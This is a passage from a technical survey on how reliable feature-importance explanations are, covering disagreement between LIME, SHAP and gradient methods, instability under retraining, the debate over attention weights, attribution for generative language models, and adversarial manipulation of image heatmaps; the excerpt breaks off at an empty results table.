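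Feature rankings can differ for four main reasons. The methods may define importance differently, they may rely on random samples, someone may have retrained the model, or correlated features may substitute for one another. Of these, only random sampling necessarily makes a score inaccurate.

### How much the methods disagree

Nearly all the interviewees (24 of 25) said that raw scores from different methods aren't comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different kinds of number. They looked at the top five or ten features instead, and checked which features were there, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures, including:

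feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

rank agreement = number of features in the same position in both top-k lists / k

Rank agreement counts only features that hold the same position in both rankings. If one method ranks five features A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, C, D, E, A, feature agreement is 1 but rank agreement is 0.

They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network that sorted news texts by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. Over all words, the average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27 for LIME and 0.11 for KernelSHAP. For photographs, the pixel-by-pixel correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. The correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches of the image, was 0.90.

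Krishna and colleagues also used COMPAS, a data set with seven facts about each criminal defendant and a risk score to predict. For a neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants. Feature agreement on the top five was higher, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because any two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three, and random lists share 3.6 on average.

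### Different definitions of importance

On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but methods from one pair disagreed with methods from the other. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. In the earlier example, slopes and contributions ranked the two investments in opposite orders.

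More computing power can't remove this kind of disagreement. The methods still disagreed when Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the scores to settle, including on COMPAS, where they computed exact Shapley values by running KernelSHAP on all 128 sets of features.

Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for the simpler logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method makes its own errors. Another possible reason is that some methods are equivalent only for simple models. With a zero baseline, for example, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients give the same scores for a linear model but can give different scores for a nonlinear one.

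In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from the interviews, five pairs of COMPAS explanations chosen because they conflicted. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input only 7.0%. Their most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with their intuition (32%) and the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data (23%). Few of these reasons relate closely to what the user wanted to know about the model.

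The study's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either resolve disagreements with personal rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve them. That figure represents 12 of the 14 participants who had encountered the problem in their own work.

### Random sampling

LIME and KernelSHAP usually rely on random samples, so running either one twice on the same model and input can give two rankings. If the true scores of two features differ by Δ, and the estimated difference varies between runs with standard deviation σ, the chance that a run puts them in the wrong order is roughly

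Φ(−Δ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ equal to σ, the chance is 16%. Four times as many samples halve σ and reduce the chance to about 2%.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads measured how much KernelSHAP's feature rankings vary between runs on the same model. They trained one neural network to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements and ran KernelSHAP on it 20 times, each time with 50 new background examples. They ranked the features by average absolute score over many patients and called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. Of the 435 pairs, 47 (11%) were unstable. With 200 background examples, 18 (4%) were unstable.

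The background examples also serve as the baseline, so each run measured the scores against a slightly different baseline. Part of this "noise" is therefore a real difference in what the runs measured. The rest is ordinary error, which a user can detect by rerunning the software with a different random seed.

### Retraining the model

When Caraker and colleagues compared 20 retrained networks instead, 380 of the 435 pairs (87%) were unstable. This figure is probably too high, because each model in their main experiments also had its own test patients. They checked this with boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Using the same test patients for every model cut the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102. Even so, retraining changed the rankings far more than sampling did.

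Training involves chance, such as a network's starting weights or the rows of data that each tree uses. Different random seeds can therefore produce about equally accurate models that use the features differently, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Fixing the seed makes a ranking reproducible, but another seed could still give a different ranking. When Caraker and colleagues removed the randomness from their boosted trees and trained them on different 80% samples of the data, 45 pairs were still unstable.

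A simulated lender received 10,000 applications with five correlated types of income, including salary and bonus. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for denial depended on which of 25 models produced the explanation. Each explanation could be accurate about its own model, but the reason an applicant received would depend on the random seed.

### Two identical columns

Suppose a lender's table accidentally contains income twice, in columns A and B, and the model is

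f = w₁ × A + w₂ × B

If the weights add up to 1, the output equals the applicant's income however the model splits them. The training data can't favour one split over another, because A and B are always equal. For an applicant whose income is 3 (in thousands of euros) above average, SHAP gives these scores when it fills in missing features independently:

| Weights on A and B | Score of A | Score of B | Sum |
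|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ½ and ½ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- faithful: if a model gives A a higher score than B, the ranking puts A above B;
- stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce;
- complete: the ranking always puts one feature above the other and never reports a tie.

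"Complete" here has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP scores, which concerns their sum.

This follows because a complete ranking must put either A or B on top, and a stable one must keep the same order for every model. Putting A on top is unfaithful to the model in the second row, and putting B on top is unfaithful to the model in the first.

The proof requires only two possible models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders, so the columns don't have to be identical. If two features are interchangeable in the data, any model that scores them unequally has an equally accurate counterpart with their roles swapped. Training with no built-in preference for either feature is then equally likely to produce either order.

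For features that are merely correlated, the theorem doesn't determine how often the order flips. The flip rate depends on the ratio of the difference in their importance, Δ, to how much that difference varies between models, σ. The formula Φ(−Δ/σ) predicted the flip rate well when Δ/σ was at least 0.5. Below 0.5, it overestimated the rate, predicting 40% on average when the measured rate was 18%.

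In the tumour data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order flipped only 2% of the time. In a set of 32,581 real loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, even though one had a correlation of 0.86.

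The type of model matters too. Lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one column and drop the other. In boosted trees, the column that the first tree uses leaves less for the other to explain. For features with correlation ρ, Caraker and colleagues' idealised analysis predicts that the favoured one will score higher by a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²)

which is 5.3 when ρ is 0.9. In their simulations, the trees used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often at that correlation. Random forests build their trees separately, so they divide the credit more evenly.

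To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets and found instability in 52 of them (68%). Their introduction describes instability as a change in the most important feature, but they counted a data set as unstable if any correlated pair of features flipped in more than 10% of the models. A data set with hundreds of pairs can easily meet that condition, which may partly explain why the share was 93% among data sets with at least 20 features.

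### Averaging over many models

Their remedy, called DASH, is to train many models with different seeds and average each feature's absolute SHAP scores. Averaging the first two rows of the income table gives 1.5 for each column, which is a tie. When two features really differ in importance, averaging over M models divides the variance of the estimated difference by M. To keep the chance of a reversed order at or below 5%, the user needs about

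M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

For the perimeter and area of the nuclei, Δ/σ was about 0.15, so about 120 models are needed. Their order still flipped 30% of the time in averages over 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50 models, but they had only 50 in total, so presumably every average of 50 used the same models.

Averaging loses completeness because it reports ties. In practice the averages are almost never exactly equal, so the user needs a rule for when to treat a difference as a tie. Caraker and colleagues use a standard significance test.

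Averaging also gives up faithfulness to the model in use. If the lender uses the model in the first row, which ignores column B, a tie is wrong for that model. In the lender simulation, averaging gave every rejected applicant a stable top reason, and Caraker and colleagues consider such rankings defensible in reports to regulators. This is doubtful if the regulator wants to know why a particular model rejected someone, because the average also describes models that played no part in the decision. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own scores with a warning that the order is unstable.

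They also suggest reporting one total for a group of correlated features, which may often be better. In the income table, the total is 3 in every row, so it is stable and correct for each model. The version of SHAP that estimates missing features from the known ones is also stable here, giving each column 1.5 in every row, but it has the drawback described earlier of crediting a column that the model ignores.

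### Measurements of stability in 2026

Rankings can also change when the input changes slightly. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested heatmaps on about 70,000 images and four networks. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it. Cameras and software routinely make such changes, and none was designed to alter the explanation. The study compared the heatmaps only when the network's label stayed the same.

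The table shows their averages for ImageNet, the only one of their three data sets the networks were trained to classify. They rescaled rank correlation so that 0.5 meant no relation, and the table converts it back to the usual scale. The overlap score compares the 100 highest values in the two heatmaps.

| Method | Rank correlation | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.06 |
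| LIME | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.14 | 0.04 |

An overlap score of 0.06 means that only about 11 of the top 100 values stayed in the top 100.

Some of this instability comes from the test itself. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared the maps position by position and describe no realignment of the second map. A heatmap that correctly shifted with a dog to its new position would therefore score lower for stability. Grad-CAM's score drops less because each cell of its 7-by-7 grid is 32 pixels wide. LIME also draws new random samples for each image, so its result includes sampling noise.

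The number of image pairs behind each average is also unclear. The reported share of ImageNet pairs that kept their label is 63.3%, averaged over the five changes, but the highest rates listed for the individual changes average only about 41%, so these figures conflict.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, tested stability under noise, redundant features, retraining and the passage of time. Their score is

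reliability = 1/(1 + drift)

where drift is the average distance between the explanations before and after a change. For a model of brain recordings, adding a redundant feature produced a drift of 0.97 for Integrated Gradients and 0.91 for SHAP, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.51 and 0.52. These figures need caution. One of the drifts in the same table is negative, which is impossible for a distance, and the method that Sengupta and colleagues favour has zero drift by construction.

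As a control, the study included an "explanation" that gave the same scores to every input. It had a perfect reliability of 1 over time, but a simple model built on the features it selected explained none of the variation in the target. Gradient times input had a reliability of only 0.21, yet the features it selected explained 87%. Stability is therefore a poor goal on its own, because a method can achieve it by ignoring both the model and the input.

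Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on data where the right explanation was known. Correlation between features affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did. They also concluded that a sound evaluation requires repeating the experiment with several random seeds.

### Does disagreement mean that one explanation is wrong?

Two explanations can give a feature opposite signs and both be correct, so the data scientist with two explanations of a loan denial did not have to conclude that only one could be trusted. In the earlier one-feature model, whose output rises and then falls, the Integrated Gradients score is correctly positive and the gradient is correctly negative.

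The strongest defence of the methods is that they measure different things, so their rankings needn't match. This defence also covers retraining, since two models can use the same features differently and each can have an accurate explanation. It doesn't cover sampling noise, because the two runs are estimating the same number, and if their estimates differ, at least one must be wrong.

The defence helps only users who know which question they are asking. The reasons people gave in Krishna and colleagues' study suggest that many choose a method without first deciding what question they want it to answer.

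Even when methods agree, their scores may be inaccurate. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs, but both work by switching off the same patches of the image. If the network responds strangely to images with missing patches, both sets of scores may be wrong in the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare users some confusion, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence that the scores are right.

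Users who pick the method that does best on a test of faithfulness still have to choose the test. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such tests on tabular data, notes that there are so many that users still don't know how to proceed. Even with the deletion tests described earlier, the winning method changed with the values that replaced the deleted features. Users have to decide what "important" should mean before they choose a test.

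## Are importance scores for language models any better?

Text seems to offer a way around choosing a method, because many language models compute something like importance scores as part of every prediction. These are attention weights: the network gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. It then uses them to average the words' internal representations, which are lists of numbers:

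summary = Σ αₜhₜ

Here αₜ is the weight of word t and hₜ is its representation. By the late 2010s, researchers often drew the weights as a heatmap over the text and took the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction.

### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the habit of treating attention weights as importance scores, using networks that read a text word by word in both directions. One network put most of its attention on "waste" when it classified a film review as negative. They kept everything else fixed and searched for different weights that gave the same answer. They found a set that put the attention on "was" and left the output at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006.

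They got similar results for many other texts, but not all. One exception was a network that diagnosed diabetes from hospital notes. A few telling words seemed to determine its positive predictions, and shuffling the weights changed those predictions a lot.

The likely reason is that these networks mix the words before they apply attention, so the representation of "was" may already contain information about "waste". If two words both have a representation of 0.9, their weighted average is 0.9 whatever the weights are. In line with this, the average rank correlations between attention and gradients were only 0.08 to 0.47 on seven classification data sets. For simpler networks that don't mix the words first, they were 0.65 to 0.81.

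Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently reached a similar conclusion by setting attention weights to zero. In networks that assign attention to whole sentences, they removed either the sentence with the most attention or a random one. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the network's decision. They also removed items one at a time until the decision changed, which often took fewer removals when they ranked the items by gradient than when they ranked them by attention.

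Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a second set of weights doesn't make the first one wrong, because attention may provide *an* explanation without being the only possible one. They also considered the comparison unfair because Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so there are 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve.

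Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore proposed four tests:

- Replace the learned weights with equal ones. On two news data sets the network did almost as well, so those tasks say little about attention either way.
- Retrain with different random seeds, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
- Give the weights to a simpler model that looks at each word separately, and see whether they help it.
- Train one network to match the original's predictions on all texts while making its attention as different as possible.

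The last test did produce alternative networks. For film reviews, one was as accurate as the original, although its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.62, where the maximum possible difference is 0.69. But those weights worked poorly in the simpler model. The table shows the simpler model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences from reviews | Full film reviews |
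|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| From the original network | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| From the network trained to differ | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

This is good evidence that ordinary attention picks out words that help predict the right answer, but weaker evidence that the original network relied on those words, because the simpler model is a different model. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that their results should make anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention hesitate, and they defended attention mainly as a plausible explanation.

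Researchers still disagree. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, and checks it by removing the sentences that received the most attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model told not to use a certain word. The forbidden word received 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it failed, so attention could not explain the difference in behavior. The paper treats attention as a sign of where information can flow, not of what the model does with it.

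Newer models also have many more sets of weights. According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), one small Llama model has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 512 sets of weights for every word it produces. Someone who draws a single heatmap has to pick one set or combine them. Attention weights can still help identify which words to examine, but removing those words and rerunning the model gives better evidence of their importance.

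### Explaining a text instead of a label

A classifier gives one answer per text. A model that writes text produces one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each token depends on the prompt x and on everything written so far:

P(response | prompt) = Πₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A user has to choose whether to explain one token, a sentence or the whole response. The tokens already written are hard to classify because they are both outputs of the model and inputs to its next step.

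*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier word can receive credit for "noir", Integrated Gradients gives most of it to "Le chien est", the words that make an adjective likely to come next. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". The two results answer different questions, and both are reasonable.

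Misreading these scores can lead an engineer to look for the wrong fault. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarising a document, and the scores for the invented word fall mostly on the summary's own earlier words. The engineer may conclude that the document played no part, although the scores only show which words helped predict the next one. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. It is easy to make because the model's own words can receive a large share of the score. On 120 short questions, they received 29% of the total absolute score, compared with 25% for the question, 10% for the standing instructions and 36% for formatting tokens.

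Scores that leave out the model's own words have another problem, because the prompt may have influenced the answer through those words. Suppose the prompt is "A box holds 6 eggs. Ann buys 4 boxes. She breaks 5 eggs. How many are left?" The model first writes "Ann has 24 eggs" and then "19 are left". The final sentence may depend directly on only the 24 and the 5, so the 6 and the 4 would get no direct credit.

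Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this indirect influence with a method called CAGE. It uses an existing method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier one, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. These scores become the links of a graph. The total influence of prompt sentence p on generated sentence t is then

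total(p, t) = direct(p, t) + Σ direct(i, t) × total(p, i)

where the sum runs over the generated sentences i that come before t. Suppose the final sentence about the eggs gets 0.6 of its influence from "Ann has 24 eggs" and 0.4 from "She breaks 5 eggs", and the sentence about the 24 eggs depends equally on the first two sentences of the prompt.

| Prompt sentence | Direct influence on "19 are left" | Total influence |
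|---|---|---|
| A box holds 6 eggs | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Ann buys 4 boxes | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| She breaks 5 eggs | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, using four models and five underlying methods. They measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences that received roughly an equal part of the credit. CAGE beat direct scores in 17 of 20 comparisons and raised coverage by 40% on average. The average gain was 87% for two methods that replace parts of the input and about 9% for the other three. The best coverage in any comparison was only 0.64.

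Coverage measures whether the scores match what a person needs to solve the problem, but a model might solve it differently. Deletion tests come closer to testing faithfulness. When Walker and Ewetz ran them on whole prompt sentences, CAGE did better than direct scores in all 80 comparisons in their main results. The average improvement was 11% on two data sets and 16% on the arithmetic problems.

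Multiplying scores along a path can still credit text that had no effect on the answer. The name "Ann" influences the wording of "Ann has 24 eggs", and that sentence influences the final answer, but the name has no effect on the number 19. CAGE would still give the name some credit. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any sentence that made the output less likely, though Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results worse. They present the graph as a simplified account of influence, not as a description of the model's internal calculations.

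### A test that rewarded random scores

On text, too, deletion tests create off-distribution inputs, because removing words leaves broken sentences. In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test that uses the scores as probabilities. If a word has a score of 0.8, the test keeps it 80% of the time and otherwise blanks it by replacing its representation with zeros. Let D be how far the model's probabilities for the next token then move, and D₀ how far they move when every word is blank:

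sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

A high value means the kept words were enough to preserve the prediction. A companion test, comprehensiveness, blanks high-scoring words more often and measures D/D₀, which should be large.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this design. The sufficiency test keeps, on average, a number of words equal to the sum of the scores, so a method can do better just by giving higher scores. A method that gave every word a score of 0.99 would keep nearly the whole text and get an excellent result without distinguishing between words.

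They ran the original test on film reviews with a Llama model. Grad-ELLM is their own method, which combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Sufficiency | Average number of words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.087 | 20 |
| Gradient | 0.087 | 21 |
| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 19 |
| Attention | 0.052 | 17 |
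| Value Zeroing | 0.032 | 8 |

Random scores came second because they left about four times as many words in place as most of the real methods did.

Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of words, π. It raises each score s to a power a, chosen so that the average of sᵃ is π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of the words on average. To raise that to π = 70%, the correction uses a = ½, which changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.5 and leaves their order unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results in one number.

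With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, and no method was clearly best. Grad-ELLM, which came first in the original test, ranked seventh of nine on average for each model. It had the best average comprehensiveness on both, but on one model that lead depended on a single data set of yes-or-no questions, where the values were several times larger than elsewhere. Without that data set, three other methods would have scored better than Grad-ELLM.

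The correction makes the comparison fairer, but random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on average comprehensiveness for one model and two for the other. On a data set of short reviews, most methods had an advantage in sufficiency only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the model needs more context. Texts with blanked words are also still off-distribution.

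Other tests also give mixed results. In *ICE* (2026), importance scores did worse than chance in 18 of 56 English deletion set-ups. Most of these failures involved gradients, which gave the highest scores to words such as "the" at the start of a sentence rather than to the relevant content. The scores' agreement with human judgements was unrelated to their faithfulness, so a user could not have spotted the bad explanations by checking whether they made sense. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, since conclusions can change with the task and the model.

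### Stating what a score should predict

As a remedy, Nguyen proposes publishing an "attribution contract" with every set of scores. The table shows the contract's five parts for each of the two questions that the engineer with the faulty summary might have confused.

| Part of the contract | Which words helped predict the invented word? | Which part of the document led to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model score | Log-probability of the word | Log-probability of the word |
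| Held fixed | Nothing | The summary so far |
| Output to explain | The invented word | The invented word |
| How the model generates | One token after another | One token after another |
| What can receive credit | Document and summary so far | Document only |

These choices affect the rankings. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, the new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and nearly half of the top five changed. The choice of model score also mattered. A language model first computes a raw number for each possible token, then turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Explaining the raw number, the probability or its logarithm gave different rankings, with correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 between them. The raw number concerns one token, while its probability also depends on the raw numbers of the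 other tokens.

A faithfulness test should use the same setup as the explanation it tests. The tester changes only the features that can receive credit, keeps the rest fixed and measures the same model score. If the importance scores explain a complete response, the tester has to measure the probability of that original response, because the scores don't explain a newly generated one.

Nguyen also found that completeness is a poor substitute for such a test. The main model in these experiments was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the input, the model may switch sub-networks, which can make its output jump. Slopes don't reflect these jumps. If an output is 0 up to the halfway point and 1 after it, every slope is zero, and so is the score. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores was typically off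 from the true total by 47%, or by 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of sub-networks fixed. Yet the rankings beat random ones for 91% of the tokens in a deletion test.

Specifying a question in a contract doesn't guarantee that the scores answer it, since Integrated Gradients can still give the wrong sign for the effect of a small change. The user also still has to decide which question matters.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead build the prediction into the definition of the score:

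score = log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with one token unknown)]

To treat a token as unknown, they average the answer's probability over every token that could appear in its place, weighted by how likely the model considers each one given the rest of the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model would answer "Paris" with probability 0.9. If the only other option were a country for which that probability is 0.1, and both countries were equally likely, the average would be 0.5. The score for "France" would be log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, because knowing the word makes "Paris" 1.8 times as probable.

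This definition is unusually clear, but it has a familiar weakness. If the prompt also mentions the Eiffel Tower, the model could guess the missing country, and "France" would score close to zero even if the model uses it. A low score therefore means that the rest of the prompt supplied the information. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight models but only seven prompts, so there is still little evidence of how useful the scores are in practice.

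Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, change both the model and the definition of a faithful explanation. They call an explanation faithful if it predicts the effects of stated changes that the model learned to handle in training. Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to write by filling in hidden tokens, so a hidden token is an ordinary input for it. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of deletion tests, which is that removing a word can give a model an unfamiliar input.

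This approach appears to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But a model has to be trained this way from the start, so the approach can't repair the explanations of models already in use.

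## Can a tiny change to the input alter the explanation but not the prediction?

Rotating or brightening a photograph can accidentally change its heatmap. Researchers have also deliberately looked for edits, too slight for anyone to notice, that change the explanation but not the prediction. These edits are a variant of the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Because the prediction stays the same, monitoring predictions would not reveal the attack.

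Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) that tiny changes to the input can alter explanations from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT without changing the prediction. They used 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small network trained on ImageNet, classified correctly. A program searched for edits that changed the heatmap as much as possible without moving any pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed. In one case, the network still recognised a trailer truck after the edit, but the focus of the heatmap moved to a cloud above the truck.

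Random noise alone can change which pixels an explanation ranks highest. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. The heatmap kept its overall shape, however, and deliberate edits altered the explanations far more. Integrated Gradients was the most robust method.

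Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made heatmaps match a target of their choice. They edited a photograph of a dog until its heatmap looked like the heatmap of a cat. They made another heatmap display the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six methods on 100 ImageNet images each, using the VGG-16 network. The network gave every edited image the same label as before, and the median change in its output was around 0.001. The six methods included Guided Backpropagation and PatternAttribution, which had not been affected by the hidden cat in the test with shifted data. Gradient heatmaps from three other networks were about as easy to manipulate.

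It is less obvious who would make such a change. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that someone who wants to overturn a decision could alter their own input so that the decision appears to rest on a forbidden feature. Ghorbani and colleagues worry about a doctor who uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy. A company that wants to hide discrimination can more easily change the model itself.

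### A ripple too small to matter

A function with two features shows how an explanation can change so much more than the output:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 × sin(10,000 × x₂)

The second term never adds or subtracts more than 0.01, so for most purposes the output is just x₁. But the term's slope with respect to x₂ is 0.01 × 10,000 × cos(10,000 × x₂), which varies between −100 and 100. The table shows three inputs with x₁ = 1 and values of x₂ that differ only in the fourth decimal place.

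| x₂ | Output | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.000157 | 1.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.000314 | 1 | 1 | −100 |

According to the gradient, x₂ is a hundred times as important as x₁ in the first row and irrelevant in the second. In the third row, it is again a hundred times as important as x₁, but in the opposite direction. The first and third rows have the same output.

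A ripple of height a and frequency k changes the output by at most a, but its slope reaches a × k. A ripple a tenth as high and a hundred times as frequent therefore changes the output a tenth as much but is ten times as steep. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs, so it does little to remove such ripples.

Integrated Gradients is stable in this example because the score of x₂ from a zero baseline is the height of the ripple, but it can fail when the ripple depends on the difference between two features, as in x₁ + 0.01 × sin(10,000 × (x₂ − x₃)). At the input (1, 1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x₂ a score of 100 and x₃ a score of −100, which cancel in the total. Raising x₃ by 0.000314 reduces both scores to zero, and the output is still 1.

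### Curvature and the number of pixels

The slope can change this fast because the function is sharply curved. Curvature depends on the second derivative, the rate at which the slope itself changes. For the ripple it reaches 0.01 × 10,000², or one million. For a model with many features, the second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, and Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) use it to limit how far a gradient explanation can move:

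change in the gradient ≤ largest size of the Hessian × length of the path between the inputs

In the example, the limit is 1,000,000 × 0.000314 = 314, and the actual change is 200.

In the 2019 paper's geometric version, all the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface is flat, the gradients are parallel everywhere. If it is tightly folded, moving a short distance along it is enough to reverse the gradient's direction. For the ripple, the surface is a zigzag line, and the gradient turns by almost 179 degrees between the first and third rows of the table. The distance along the zigzag is also about 64 times the straight-line distance, so two inputs can look nearly identical and still be far apart on the surface. The theorem covers only gradients, but Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for other kinds of heatmap because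 the attack also worked on them.

A ReLU network's output is a function of its input made up of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries between them, so an edit that moves an image across enough boundaries can give it a very different heatmap.

Images are especially vulnerable because they have so many pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a single unit g(w · x), where w is a vector of weights. If every pixel shifts by ε in the attacker's chosen direction, the unit's input moves by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. If the weights are equal and w has length 1, that sum is the square root of the number of input values, which is 28 for an MNIST digit and 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. In line with this, the small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

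A small change to the input can strengthen the effect of some units in a network and weaken that of others, which can change the ranking of the importance scores. If the network had only one unit, the change would rescale all the scores equally and leave their ranking the same. The prediction can stay almost unchanged if the input shifts at right angles to the gradient, and a photograph with 150,528 values has 150,527 independent directions in which it can do so.

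### Is the altered explanation wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network, not to the explanation methods. Their attack changes the input, and the new gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at the changed input.

This argument holds for gradients and Integrated Gradients, which both compute exactly what their formulas define. In the third row of the table, raising x₂ by 0.00001 does lower the output by 0.001, as a slope of −100 predicts. The same argument is a poor defence of Guided Backpropagation, because its scores are not the model's slope at either input.

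People can draw wrong conclusions from a correct slope. At the same point, a slope of −100 suggests that raising x₂ by 0.01 would lower the output by 1, but the ripple can't change the output by more than 0.01. Similarly, a doctor who sees a highlighted lump will assume that the network would also have relied on the lump in a nearly identical scan. That assumption holds only if the score is valid over a range at least as wide as the scanner's ordinary noise. Ghorbani and colleagues' result with random noise suggests that the range can be narrower, so the doctor could be misled even without an attacker.

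Similar inputs can also require different explanations. A lender's rule might check savings for applicants with incomes below 30,000 euros and employment for those with incomes above it. The lender could then have entirely different reasons for approving two applicants whose incomes differ by two euros, and faithful explanations should reflect that difference.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Sarpong and Commey now describe this kind of manipulation as well documented. Recent studies mostly examine how little an attacker needs and whether newer models are safer.

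In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) assume an attacker who can see a model's predictions and explanations but not its weights. They attacked images from 500 ImageNet classes on an older convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-B16), and compared the results with random noise. They measured the total absolute change in the importance scores as a percentage of the original total. The table shows one of their milder settings. DeepLIFT SHAP is a version of SHAP for neural networks.

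| Network | Explanation | Change from attack | Change from noise | Confidence change, attack / noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
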